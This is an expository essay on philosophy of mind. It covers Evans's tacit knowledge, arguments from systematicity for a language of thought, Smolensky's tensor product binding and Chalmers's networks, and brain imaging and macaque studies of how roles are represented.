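Wright asks why any of this should make us prefer a theory about the meanings of words. One could keep the list and add a causal fact, such as that a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *b*. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replies that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it delivers meanings, whatever its axioms are about. It doesn't matter much for the shared-state claim who is right, because Wright's improved list includes the shared state. He disputes whether having that state amounts to knowing an axiom about what *b* denotes.

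A related complaint is that the state may respond to the word rather than to what it stands for. Someone who could no longer recognise the sound of "Harry" would not understand any of the spoken sentences containing it. But if she still recognised Harry in the street and remembered that he was bald, the damage would be to her hearing of the word and not to her ability to think about him. Evans's example is only about understanding sentences, so this complaint matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about thought from it.

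Wright also noticed that Evans mentions twenty states although his theory has twenty-one axioms. The dispositions for names and predicates already cover what happens when a speaker combines them, so the axiom for combination adds nothing. It seems fair to reply that Evans described someone who fits the twenty-axiom theory, which has no such axiom. That theory gives the same meanings, so the correction changes little in his account.

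Wright's worry about circularity is harder to assess. Evans explains the state for a name by what it does when the speaker has a state for a predicate, and the state for a predicate by what it does when she has a state for a name. Wright accepts that our ordinary idea of understanding a word works this way, but he expects more from the description of a disposition. A theorist can describe all twenty states together, without explaining either kind first. There are ten states of each kind, and each pair of states, one from each kind, produces the right judgement about one sentence. Whether a speaker has twenty such states is a reasonable empirical question.

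His own proposal compares speakers to homing pigeons. To explain how pigeons find their way, a theorist could first write a program that would get a pigeon home and then find out how the bird embodies it. The pigeon need not know anything about the program, and its physical states need not correspond one to one with the program's axioms. This seems a sensible way to study pigeons, but without the one-to-one match we lose the easiest way to test one program against another that gives the same directions. Wright also points out that philosophers who write theories of meaning have generally not used data on how people learn and lose language. Evans and Davies describe the kind of evidence that would decide the matter, and most of it is still to be collected.

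### Shared states that are not symbols

Evans denied that the states behind language are beliefs. If I believe that something is poisonous, I might avoid it, keep it away from my family, or take small doses to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of what *b* denotes is useful only for speaking and understanding the language. Thoughts about Harry are more like the belief about poison, because a person can use them in many different plans and inferences. A shared state behind those thoughts would therefore have to affect much more than how the person understands sentences.

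A shared internal state still might not be a symbol. In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans declined to commit himself to the idea that thinking uses symbols. He preferred to say that a thought is structured because having it involves exercising several abilities together. Someone who thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice, without necessarily having a mental word for "happy" occur both times.

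Heal's example shows how little Davies's requirement implies about symbols. She imagines a woman who has a spare heart inside her and uses it, without realising, to predict how other people's hearts will behave. When the woman wonders how climbing three flights of stairs will affect a friend's heart, some mechanism tests this on the spare heart and the answer comes to her. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole family of her predictions. If one of these features changed, every prediction that depended on it would change too, just as if she had altered one axiom in a theory of hearts. By Davies's requirement she tacitly knows such a theory, even though she uses a heart rather than sentences about hearts. Heal is discussing how people predict one another's thoughts, and she suggests that we could distinguish theories from working models by requiring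 a theory to be sentence-like. That would be an extra condition, and the patterns of learning, loss and revision would not show whether it was met.

### Davies's argument for a language of thought

Davies later argued that having concepts does require a language of thought. He presented the argument in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) and called it "Aunty's own argument" in a 1992 paper. Aunty is a conservative character invented by Fodor who would sooner accept connectionism than a mental language. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge*, Davies (2004) describes her as basically a follower of Gottlob Frege, whose account of thoughts many philosophers of language build on. The argument, which he describes as relatively non-empirical, starts from ordinary ideas about thoughts, concepts and inference.

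Davies argues that having a concept partly means being ready to draw certain inferences with it, such as inferring from "John is bald" that John has little hair. The same mechanism must produce the inference whether it is about John, Harry or Mary, so drawing the inferences by luck or from a list is not enough. That mechanism can only respond to some physical property that the different thoughts about baldness share. Davies counts such a property as syntactic if it is reliably correlated with what the thoughts mean and determines how the mechanism treats them. He concludes that thoughts have syntax, which he takes to be what the language of thought hypothesis claims.

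The argument depends most on its premise about a single mechanism. Suppose Beth has a separate mechanism for each person she knows, and grows a new one whenever she meets somebody. She draws all the right inferences about who has little hair, and can explain why. Most people would say that she has the concept of being bald. Davies can reply that something must make her mechanisms alike, and that they share it. But it would be shared by the processes that build the mechanisms, and need not be involved when she draws an inference about John.

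The premise also has an awkward consequence. I can tell by reflection that I have thoughts and concepts. If philosophy shows that having them requires a certain kind of internal mechanism, I can work out that my brain contains one without examining it, which seems too easy. And if neuroscientists found that brains contain no such mechanism, nobody would ever have had a concept. Davies acknowledges that his argument may lead to this conclusion if connectionism is right. It seems more reasonable to give up the premise than to accept that conclusion. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the success of connectionism does not threaten our everyday psychology, even though she grants that everyday psychology tries to describe the inner causes of behaviour.

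Even with the premise, the argument supports only a weak kind of syntax. Suppose a machine represents each of the hundred sentences by a pile of pebbles, using the numbers in the grid. "Mary is happy" is a pile of 21. Every sentence about being happy has a number ending in 1, so a mechanism that takes pebbles away in tens and checks whether exactly one is left will respond to all and only the happy sentences. The piles for these sentences share a physical property that corresponds to being happy and determines what the mechanism does. But no pebble in the pile of 21 stands for being happy, and none stands for Mary. If the machine wrote the numeral "21" instead, the 2 would stand for Mary and the 1 for being happy, and each would be a separate part of the numeral. Davies's argument applies equally to the pile and the numeral, but only the numeral has the constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn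 want.

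## From systematic thought to sentence-like constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to show that the thought that John loves Mary has John, loving and Mary among its parts, much as the numeral "21" has a 2 and a 1. They started from the pattern of what people can and can't think, whereas Davies had started from what it takes to have a concept. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, compares this kind of inference to a survey of the cash in people's pockets. If every amount turns out to be a multiple of five cents, we can reasonably conclude, without seeing any coins, that the smallest coin is worth five cents.

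### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the 1988 argument in detail. Its main steps are these:

1. Thinking involves mental states that represent things, and a theory of thinking should account for them.
2. Thought is systematic, and this is a psychological law rather than an accident.
3. An adequate theory must explain why the law holds.
4. Only representations with parts, whose meanings depend on the meanings of those parts, would explain it.
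5. A neural network with such representations implements a language of thought, and a network without them fails to explain the law.

A network implements a language of thought if it runs that language as a computer's circuits run a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that neural networks are either a theory of the mind's circuits or an inadequate theory of thinking.

Some connectionists, such as Patricia and Paul Churchland, reject step 1 because they expect the science of the mind to do without representations. Johnson's counterexamples in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* cast doubt on step 2. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, suggests that the challenge may be to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. This weaker version of the challenge seems sensible, though it makes the "law" more like a strong tendency.

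Fodor and Pylyshyn approach step 4 through language. They assume that understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so if people who understand one sentence always understand another, people who can think the first thought must also be able to think the second. The complexity of what someone thinks does not show that the mental state behind it is complex. For example, a ship's crew could agree that a plain yellow flag means there is fever on board and the ship needs water, though the flag has no parts that correspond to the two parts of this message. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw the same distinction, and their only reason for inferring that mental representations have parts is that this would explain why people who can think certain thoughts can also think certain others.

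Aizawa illustrates the alternative with a mind that can have only four thoughts, each with its own symbol. This mind could lose any one thought and keep the rest, like the speaker who stored a hundred sentences separately. If it built its thoughts from parts, it could not lose the thought that John loves Mary without also losing the thought that Mary loves John.

The parts also explain why the thoughts that go together are about the same people and the same relation. A mind with one symbol per thought might just as well be able to think only that John loves Mary, that bears sleep in the woods and that Einstein was a physicist. On Aizawa's reading, the language of thought is appealing because it explains both why thoughts go together and why their contents are related, without further assumptions.

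This explanation works only if a part means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, the conclusion would not follow. It is also not enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it does not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

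### Why a systematic network is not enough

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network whose representations have no parts could represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Its designer could include a node for the reversed thought whenever there is a node for the original. They object that the same materials could equally well be used to build a network with only one of the two nodes. Such a network amounts to a list of thoughts, and in their words "any collection of items is a possible list".

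Fodor and Brian McLaughlin repeated the point in 1990, in a passage that Aizawa quotes. One can wire a network so that it can represent that *a* bears relation *R* to *b* if and only if it can represent that *b* bears *R* to *a*. But one can equally wire a network so that it can represent that John loves Mary only if it can also represent a thought about different things in a different relation, such as that turtles are slower than rabbits. Connectionism permits both networks, so it doesn't explain why all the minds we meet are systematic.

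Connectionists can't explain systematicity just by adding that all biological networks happen to be systematic. Phillips imagines that only networks with an even number of nodes are systematic. A connectionist could then add that every brain has an even number of nodes. The theory would fit the facts, but nobody would have any other reason to believe the added assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn want a mechanism that ensures that minds are systematic, and they say the only known one is a system of symbols with parts. McLaughlin still defends this challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

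### From "p and q" to "p"

The argument so far concerns which thoughts people can have, and it would be sound even if no mental process were sensitive to the parts of those thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn have a separate argument about reasoning. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from the premise that John and Mary went can also infer it from the premise that John, Mary and Susan went. We do not find people who can do this with two names and with four but not with three.

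Their explanation is that both premises have the same form, a string of statements joined by "and". A single mental operation can detach a statement from any premise of this form, whatever the statements are about. In a network with one node for "p and q" and another for "p and q and r", each node needs its own connection to the node for "p", and training may strengthen one connection but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the arguments from productivity and from systematic thought involve no claims about computation. Only the argument from inference supports the claim that a single mental operation handles both premises.

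It supports that claim less firmly than the examples suggest. Horgan and Tienson object that people depart from the rules of deduction more often than they would if they applied rigid mechanical rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for some failures, and would not be surprised by a mind that could infer "a" from "a or b" and "not b" but could not manage the same inference with five alternatives. That is reasonable, but the prediction is hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which inferences are too long. Inferring "p" from "p and q" is also one of the easiest inferences, so it may not be representative.

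The pattern also doesn't show what the operation responds to. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that it responds only to the form of the mental symbol for "and", as a computer does when it manipulates a formal language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think the symbol's meaning can also affect what the operation does. Both accounts predict that people who can infer "p" from one conjunction can infer it from another.

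### A grammar that leaves out Mary's love

Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compared the argument with explanatory arguments from the history of science and found that it sets a very high standard. One of his comparisons, as Phillips describes it, concerns planets that sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to account for this, and had no other reason to believe in the circles. If the planets and the Earth all go round the Sun, the backward motion follows from their changing relative positions. Aizawa agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionism needs the equivalent of extra circles to explain systematicity, but he argues that the language of thought needs them too.

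A toy grammar that Phillips uses can show why. It has three rules:

- A sentence consists of a subject, the word "loves" and an object.
- The subject is John or Mary.
- The object is John or Mary.

This grammar generates four sentences, including "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Now change the second rule so that the subject can only be John, and the third so that the object can only be Mary. The grammar still builds sentences from parts, and the meaning of each sentence still depends on the parts and their arrangement, but the only sentence it generates is "John loves Mary". There are four ways of filling in the second and third rules that allow "John loves Mary":

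| Possible subjects | Possible objects | Sentences | "Mary loves John"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Mary | 1 | no |
| John | John, Mary | 2 | no |
| John, Mary | Mary | 2 | no |
| John, Mary | John, Mary | 4 | yes |

So three of the four grammars lack "Mary loves John". To get systematicity, the theorist has to assume that whatever can be a subject can also be an object, which structured representation alone doesn't imply. Similarly, a symbol system could have an inference rule for detaching a statement from a pair but none for detaching one from a group of three.

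Hadley noticed the same symmetry but concluded that both theories explain systematicity, since each guarantees it once the theorist adds the right assumption. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that a guarantee isn't an explanation if the added assumption is arbitrary. Phillips suspects that this standard of explanation is at fault, and that a comparison with astronomy may not suit cognitive science. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, grants that structured representation may not strictly entail systematicity but thinks it still gives a much more robust explanation than connectionism.

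Martínez-Manrique's view has some merit. The systematic grammar is simpler than the others because it needs only one category, names, and one rule, that a sentence is a name followed by "loves" and a name. Fodor and Pylyshyn also cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases differently. This gives some support to the single category, though it is close to being another instance of the pattern that needs explaining. And a grammar with few categories and rules may not be simple for a brain to implement.

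Bayes' rule helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose a thinker can think, for each of twenty pairs of people, that one member loves the other, and nobody is in more than one pair. We then test whether she can think the reverse for each pair. If her mind has one symbol per thought, and each reversed thought has an independent even chance of being available, the chance that all twenty are available is about one in a million. Now suppose her mind is structured, with separate lists of subjects and objects, and each name on one list has an independent even chance of being on the other. A reversal needs both names to be on both lists, which has a chance of one in four, so the chance of all twenty reversals is about one in a trillion. By this crude measure, the structured hypothesis predicts the reversals less well than the unstructured one, unless we also assume that the two lists contain the same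 names.

If she passes all twenty tests, the serious candidates are therefore the versions of each theory that include an extra assumption. Let *w* be the probability that a structured mind uses a single list of names, and let *v* be the probability that a mind without structure contains something that always supplies the reversed thought. The likelihood ratio in favour of structure is then roughly *w*/*v*. If *w* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.01, the ratio is about 50, and more tests of the same kind will hardly change it. Aizawa is right that *w* isn't automatically 1. But the evidence can still strongly favour structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim, if *v* is tiny. They think *v* is tiny because they know of no mechanism that would supply the reversed thoughts in a mind without structure.

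### Evolution, the world and the ascription of thoughts

Several of their critics have proposed such a mechanism, or at least a reason to expect one. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick, as well as Kim Sterelny, suggested that evolution could make thought systematic. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) considers an insect-like creature with only four thoughts: that warm food is near, that cold food is near, that warm water is near, and that cold water is near. The creature might be born with one node for each thought because its ancestors did better with all four. Its thoughts would then be systematic even though they had no parts.

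Lormand accepts this explanation for the insect but not for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person. A friend of John's who meets Mary for the first time today can at once think that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, and her genes cannot have contained a symbol for either thought. Evolution might have given her a general ability to form such thoughts, but that ability is what needs explaining, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it is a language of thought. They also concede that an animal may have a single unstructured representation that responds to something as important as the shape of a predator.

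Horgan and Tienson explain systematicity by the structure of the world. Animals survive by keeping track of objects whose properties and relations constantly change, so an animal that can register the dog chasing the cat also needs to be able to register the cat chasing the dog. This explains why systematic minds would do well, but not what makes them systematic. If the idea is that minds learn the pattern from experience, it also predicts gaps where experience includes only one of the two arrangements. Yet anyone who can think that a postman is carrying a letter can also think that a letter is carrying a postman, even though that never happens.

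A related proposal, from Gomila, Travieso and Lobo, is that thought gets its systematicity from language. Aizawa replies with the example of a child who knows the names John and Mary and the verb "loves", and so understands four sentences. When she learns "likes", the number rises to eight, and when she learns the passive, it rises to sixteen. If her language had parts but her thoughts did not, it is unclear why the range of thoughts she can have should grow too. She might be able to work out the grammar of a new sentence and still be unable to think what it says. Martínez-Manrique adds that this proposal still explains systematicity by a system of recombinable parts. That seems right, but if the parts were those of English, the argument from systematicity would no longer support a separate mental language.

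Andy Clark, like Evans, made systematicity part of what it is to have thoughts. On this view, the reversed thought has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis about a thinker's inner workings, so passing the test favours none of them.

Lormand's answer is like Johnson's reply to the stipulation that nothing unsystematic counts as a thought. We can still ask why people have thoughts rather than "pseudothoughts", which are exactly like thoughts except that they come without their recombinations. Positing one symbol per thought answers this no better than it answered the original question. Martínez-Manrique reports a similar reply from McLaughlin, that a conceptual requirement would make the challenge harder to escape because it would constrain anything that thinks. So Clark's proposal rewords the problem without giving the connectionist a higher value of *v*.

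### Parts without a vocabulary

The ability claim is a premise of the argument, so the argument cannot add to the evidence for it. The argument supports the shared-state claim well, because something must connect the thought that John loves Mary with the thought that Mary loves John, and proposals without a common element don't work well as accounts of human thought. It also supports the constituent claim, provided that *w* is much larger than *v*. Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that the parts are literally present in the whole, but the argument does not show this.

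A variant of the pebble machine, in which piles represent who loves whom, shows why. John's number is 1 and Mary's is 2, and the size of a pile is ten times the lover's number plus the beloved's number. A pile of 12 pebbles therefore represents that John loves Mary, and a pile of 21 represents that Mary loves John. Any machine that can apply this formula to two people can also apply it to them in the reverse order, so it is just as systematic as a machine that writes sentences. Dividing the size of the pile by ten gives the lover's number, and the remainder is the beloved's, although once again no pebble stands for either person.

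Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* that the language of thought hypothesis doesn't require representations to contain their parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires only that representations have combinatorial structure and that processes respond to it, and Aydede thinks the traditional arguments for a language of thought justify nothing stronger. If he is right, networks such as Smolensky's and Chalmers's, which are designed to encode parts without containing them, could have a language of thought. Fodor and McLaughlin disagree, since they require a constituent to occur whenever the whole does. Systematicity is equally probable on both views, so it doesn't favor either one.

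The argument provides even less information about the inventory. The evidence about John and Mary does not show that *loves* is a primitive. A mind whose only primitive for the relation was *is loved by* could represent John's loving Mary as Mary's being loved by John, and would be just as systematic. The only rule of combination that the argument supports is that the same items can fill either place in a relation, and this holds for *loves*, *is loved by* and any other relation that works in both directions. The argument from inference likewise supports a general operation for detaching a statement from a conjunction, but doesn't show whether the mind stores "p and q and r" as three statements side by side or as a pair inside a pair.

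## Structure carried by patterns of activity in networks and brains

The state of a neural network is a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) shows how such a vector can encode who loves whom, even though it looks nothing like a sentence. One can recover John and Mary from the vector even if neither is a part of it, roughly as with the pebble machine's piles.

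### Binding John to his role

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 0) and Mary by (0, 1). The simplest way to represent a thought about both of them is to add the vectors number by number. But then the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John are both represented by (1, 1), because the order of addition makes no difference. Adding a vector for *loves* wouldn't help, since it would be the same in both sums. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) accepts that networks with one fixed unit for each concept have this problem, because they can only switch on the units for the concepts involved.

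Smolensky's solution is to give the roles vectors as well. Let the agent, who does the loving, be (1, 0), and let the patient, who receives it, be (0, 1). John and Mary are then the fillers of these roles. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is the tensor product of the two vectors, for which the sign is ⊗. One can lay it out as a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. The code for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

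structure = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

For the two thoughts about John and Mary, this gives:

```
John loves Mary  =  John ⊗ agent  +  Mary ⊗ patient

                     1  0             0  0             1  0
                     0  0      +      0  1      =      0  1

Mary loves John  =  Mary ⊗ agent  +  John ⊗ patient

                     0  0             0  1             0  1
                     1  0      +      0  0      =      1  0
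```

The two thoughts now have different codes. Multiplying a grid by the agent vector gives the agent. This means multiplying the numbers in each row by 1 and 0 and adding the results. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Multiplying by the patient vector gives the other person. A third filler and a third role would encode *loves*.

Recovering a filler in this way is called unbinding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) find codes of this kind in language models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they note that unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. Unbinding may require a vector other than the role's own. For example, if the agent is still (1, 0) but the patient is (1, 1), multiplying the code for "John loves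 Mary" by the agent vector gives (1, 1), which is John mixed with Mary. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives John alone, because that vector cancels whatever is bound to the patient role. Three role vectors can't be linearly independent in two dimensions, so a network that represents three roles in two dimensions will get some interference. Smolensky counts it as an advantage that performance declines gradually when a structure is too big for the network.

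The method can also handle nested structures, because a sum of bindings can itself serve as a filler. In Aydede's example, "John loves Mary", one binds *loves* and *Mary* to their places in the predicate, adds the results, binds the sum to the predicate role, and adds *John* bound to the subject role. Each level of binding multiplies the number of units needed, so if every vector has ten numbers, one level needs 100 units and two levels need 1,000. Tensor products can encode the thought in either flat or nested form, so finding that a mind uses them would not settle which form it has.

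### Codes that contain their parts and codes that don't

In the grids above, the left-hand column is the agent's vector and the right-hand column is the patient's. The two left-hand units show John's pattern whenever John is the agent. Smolensky calls groups of units like these registers. One of his examples is NETtalk, a network by Sejnowski and Rosenberg that learned to pronounce written English. It takes in seven letters at a time and has a separate pool of units for each position, so the pool that represents a letter also indicates its position.

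A code like this has what the philosopher Tim van Gelder called concatenative structure, meaning that every part is physically present whenever the whole is. Written English has it too, since nobody can write "John loves the girl" without writing "girl".

Smolensky finds registers unnatural in networks and prefers to spread both fillers and roles over all the units. The parts are then no longer visible in the whole pattern. Let John and the agent role both be (1, 1), and let Mary and the patient role both be (1, −1). (A person and a role can share a vector without confusion, because fillers and roles enter the multiplication separately.) Reading each grid row by row, John bound to the agent role is 1, 1, 1, 1 and Mary bound to the patient role is 1, −1, −1, 1. The sum is 2, 0, 0, 2. John as agent would activate all four units on his own, but two of them are inactive in the code for the whole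 thought. We also can't tell from the code which patterns were added, since 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 2 have the same sum.

The same calculation gives codes for all four thoughts:

| Thought | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 3 plus unit 4 | Unit 3 minus unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Mary loves John | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| John loves John | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
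| Mary loves Mary | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the last two columns, 2 stands for John and −2 for Mary. The sum identifies the agent and the difference identifies the patient.

### Whether absent parts can have effects

In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does, and they accuse him of confusing a code that represents a structure with a code that has one. As Aydede reads them, their real worry is that if the vector for John doesn't occur in the pattern, it can't cause anything, and it would be a miracle if the network behaved as though it did.

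They are right that an absent vector has no effects. But the table shows that another feature of the pattern can play the same causal role. If an additional unit adds the activities of units 3 and 4, its own activity will be 2 whenever John is the agent and −2 whenever Mary is. It reaches that value in one step, without anything first rebuilding John's vector. The sum is an ordinary physical feature of the pattern, so its effects are not mysterious. Fodor and McLaughlin could call this sum John's constituent only if they counted a part as present whenever a later process can compute it from the whole, which is a much weaker condition than the one they stipulated.

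Four sentences are a small test, and Chalmers had already reported a larger one in 1990, using sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". Five names and five verbs gave him 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He compressed them with a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network Jordan Pollack invented. Each word is a pattern over 13 units, and the network takes in three words at a time, so it has 39 input units. It has to reproduce the same 39 numbers at its output after passing them through a middle layer of only 13 units. Once it can, the activity of the middle layer is a compressed code for all three words. For longer sentences, the network can take a compressed code as one of its three inputs. Chalmers trained it until it could encode and correctly decode all 250 sentences.

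He then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive, using 75 of the 125 pairs. When he gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. A network trained to turn passives into actives was also right every time, and neither network was given the words of a sentence separately.

This is decent evidence that a network can respond to structure without unpacking it first. If the second network had merely memorised the 75 pairs, it would have failed on the other 50. Still, the task was easier than the score suggests, because only the second network was tested on sentences it hadn't been trained on. Chalmers had trained the first on all 250 sentences, and it generalised much less well when he trained it on only some of them. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*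 attributes this to how he coded the words, and reports perfect generalisation on his original sentences with a different coding.

The test sentences were also new only as combinations. In a random set of 75 training pairs, each name is the subject about 15 times and the object about 15 times, and the chance that some name never appears in one of the two positions is far below one in a billion. A network could therefore succeed by learning fifteen separate correspondences, one for each of five subjects, five verbs and five objects. It might treat John the lover and John the beloved as two unrelated items and still score 50 out of 50. Chalmers's result is evidence against memorization of whole sentences, but not against the code that Fodor and Pylyshyn worried about, which is built from indivisible features such as "John-agent". Ruling that out would require keeping a name out of one position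 throughout training and then testing it there. The score also doesn't show whether the second network separates the words from each other, since it might partly do so in its own middle layer.

Chalmers offered the network as a counterexample to a claim about what is possible, not as a model of how people learn grammar. People can form the passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences, so the network is unrealistic, but it doesn't need to be realistic to serve as a counterexample.

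### A rival to the language of thought or a version of it

Even a network that handled every test perfectly would not satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, who want to know why minds must be systematic and not just how they could be. Chalmers replies that people could equally well have had differently wired brains, yet nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. Connectionists need to identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain why normal development produces brains with that property. He admits that they have only identified the property.

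Tensor products seem to meet part of the demand for a mechanism, because a system that can bind any filler to any role can represent Mary as the lover as easily as it can John. But they don't explain why a brain would bind fillers to roles in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise still have to explain why the mind uses a single list of names for both subjects and objects.

Chalmers also argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks leads to a false conclusion. They show that networks with one unit per concept lack compositional structure, and say the same is true when each concept is a pattern over many units. If so, no network could have compositional structure, including one that simulates a Turing machine running a language of thought. Yet everyone agrees that such a network is possible. Some readers avoid this result by taking the argument to be about any system that lacks classical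 constituents, whether or not it is a network. Chalmers answers that the first premise of this version, that such a system can't be compositional, is the point in dispute.

If Fodor and McLaughlin are right that only parts present in the whole can have effects, then the fact that people's reasoning depends on structure is strong evidence that their thoughts contain parts the way sentences contain words. Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers deny that parts must be present to have effects. If they are right, the same fact supports the constituent claim but not concatenation, and the evidence from systematic reasoning would no longer show that the mind works like a conventional computer.

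Smolensky thinks symbolic programs are brittle, and that a network which merely implemented one would be faster and better at surviving hardware faults but just as brittle. In his view, the symbolic structure of language is real but sits inside a continuous system, and rules about symbols only approximately describe what that system does. He compares this to physics, where a discrete set of particle types corresponds to structure in continuous spaces of states. If he is right, people should depart from the rules in graded ways that depend on how similar the underlying patterns are. Fodor was still unpersuaded in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). He describes Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees. If the trees explain the compositionality, one can reasonably ask how they do so when, on Smolensky's theory, no tree ever occurs in the head.

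Aydede argues from logic that networks like Smolensky's could have a language of thought. A formal system such as the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is abstract, and one can write it in many notations. The notation must give different expressions different codes, and there must be reliable procedures for building a complex expression and for recovering its parts. Gödel numbering, which Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into numbers, meets these requirements without concatenation, or putting symbols side by side. For instance, let John be 1 and Mary be 2, and let the code for a thought be 2 to the power of the lover's number times 3 to the power of the beloved's. Then "John loves Mary" is 2¹ × 3², or 18, and "Mary loves John" is 2² × 3¹, or 12. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, so one can always recover who loves whom.

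Fodor and McLaughlin would say that 18 represents a structure without having it. Aydede answers that the number belongs to a system whose rules for combining expressions are as strict as those of any written logic. He also thinks mental processes need only respond to some physical property that corresponds to the structure. The sum of units 3 and 4 would qualify. He considers it an open empirical question whether existing networks do all this well enough. Lormand holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives the networks of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

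Aydede's definition makes the hypothesis harder to test on brains. A neuroscientist who found that the parts were missing from the whole would have refuted the hypothesis under Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, but under Aydede's she would only have discovered which notation the brain uses.

### Who did it and to whom

In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex* (2015), Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene reported two experiments that looked for the parts of a sentence's meaning with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. In the first, 18 people read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck", in both active and passive forms. The two sentences use the same words, so a brain region that only added up word meanings would respond to both the same way. Frankland and Greene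 trained classifiers, programs that learn to tell patterns apart, and found a region in the upper part of the left temporal lobe where the activity patterns for the two meanings differed. Activity there also predicted how the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, responded to sentences whose emotional force depends on who does what, such as a grandfather kicking a baby and a baby kicking a grandfather.

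In the second experiment, 25 people read sentences built from four nouns and five verbs. This time the classifiers had to identify the agent (who did it) or the patient (whom it was done to) for a verb that was not in their training data. One part of the region carried information about the agent, and a neighbouring part about the patient. Frankland and Greene compare these areas to a computer's data registers, which makes the areas rather like the pools of units in NETtalk.

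Because the classifiers worked across verbs, the results give some support to the shared-state claim. Whatever marks the dog as the agent when it chases someone also seems to be present when it does something else. The results also support the idea that the representation of the whole event encodes the two participants separately. But they don't solve the "John-agent" problem. The pattern for the dog as agent is in one patch of tissue and the pattern for the dog as patient is in another, and the experiment doesn't show that the two have anything in common.

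McCoy and colleagues discuss the same possibility for language models. A model could have one vector for cats as subject and an unrelated vector for cats as object. They think this unlikely because the model would have to learn a separate vector for every word in every position. That's reasonable for a large vocabulary, but with four nouns and two roles a brain would need only eight patterns. A better test would use many nouns. Researchers could learn how agent patterns map to patient patterns for most of the nouns, then predict the patient pattern for one they had left out. The prediction should succeed if the brain binds one representation of a dog to different roles, and should do no better than chance if the brain has unrelated features for each role.

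### Monkeys that remember sequences

In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), Yang Xie and colleagues taught two monkeys to watch a sequence of up to three locations light up, out of six arranged in a ring on a screen, and to reproduce it after a delay. During the delay, the researchers recorded thousands of individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for short-term memory, using a microscope technique that makes active cells glow.

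The activity during the delay was close to a sum of separate contributions, one for each position in the sequence. Each contribution varied within its own subspace, a limited set of directions in the space of all possible patterns. This is roughly like moving an object across the floor of a room without changing its height, so that someone can measure the height without knowing the floor position. Similarly, researchers could read off the second location in a sequence without knowing the first or third. What they learned from some sequences also applied to sequences they had not used, and the arrangement helped to explain the monkeys' errors.

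This looks much like Smolensky's formula, with locations as fillers and positions in the sequence as roles. The subspaces belonged to heavily overlapping groups of neurons, unlike the separate areas that Frankland and Greene found. The four-unit table has a similar overlap, since units 3 and 4 are both needed to identify either person. The two studies' results may differ partly because of their methods. Functional MRI averages over many neurons and is much better at finding separate patches of tissue than overlapping groups of cells, so Frankland and Greene were more likely to find registers than spread-out codes.

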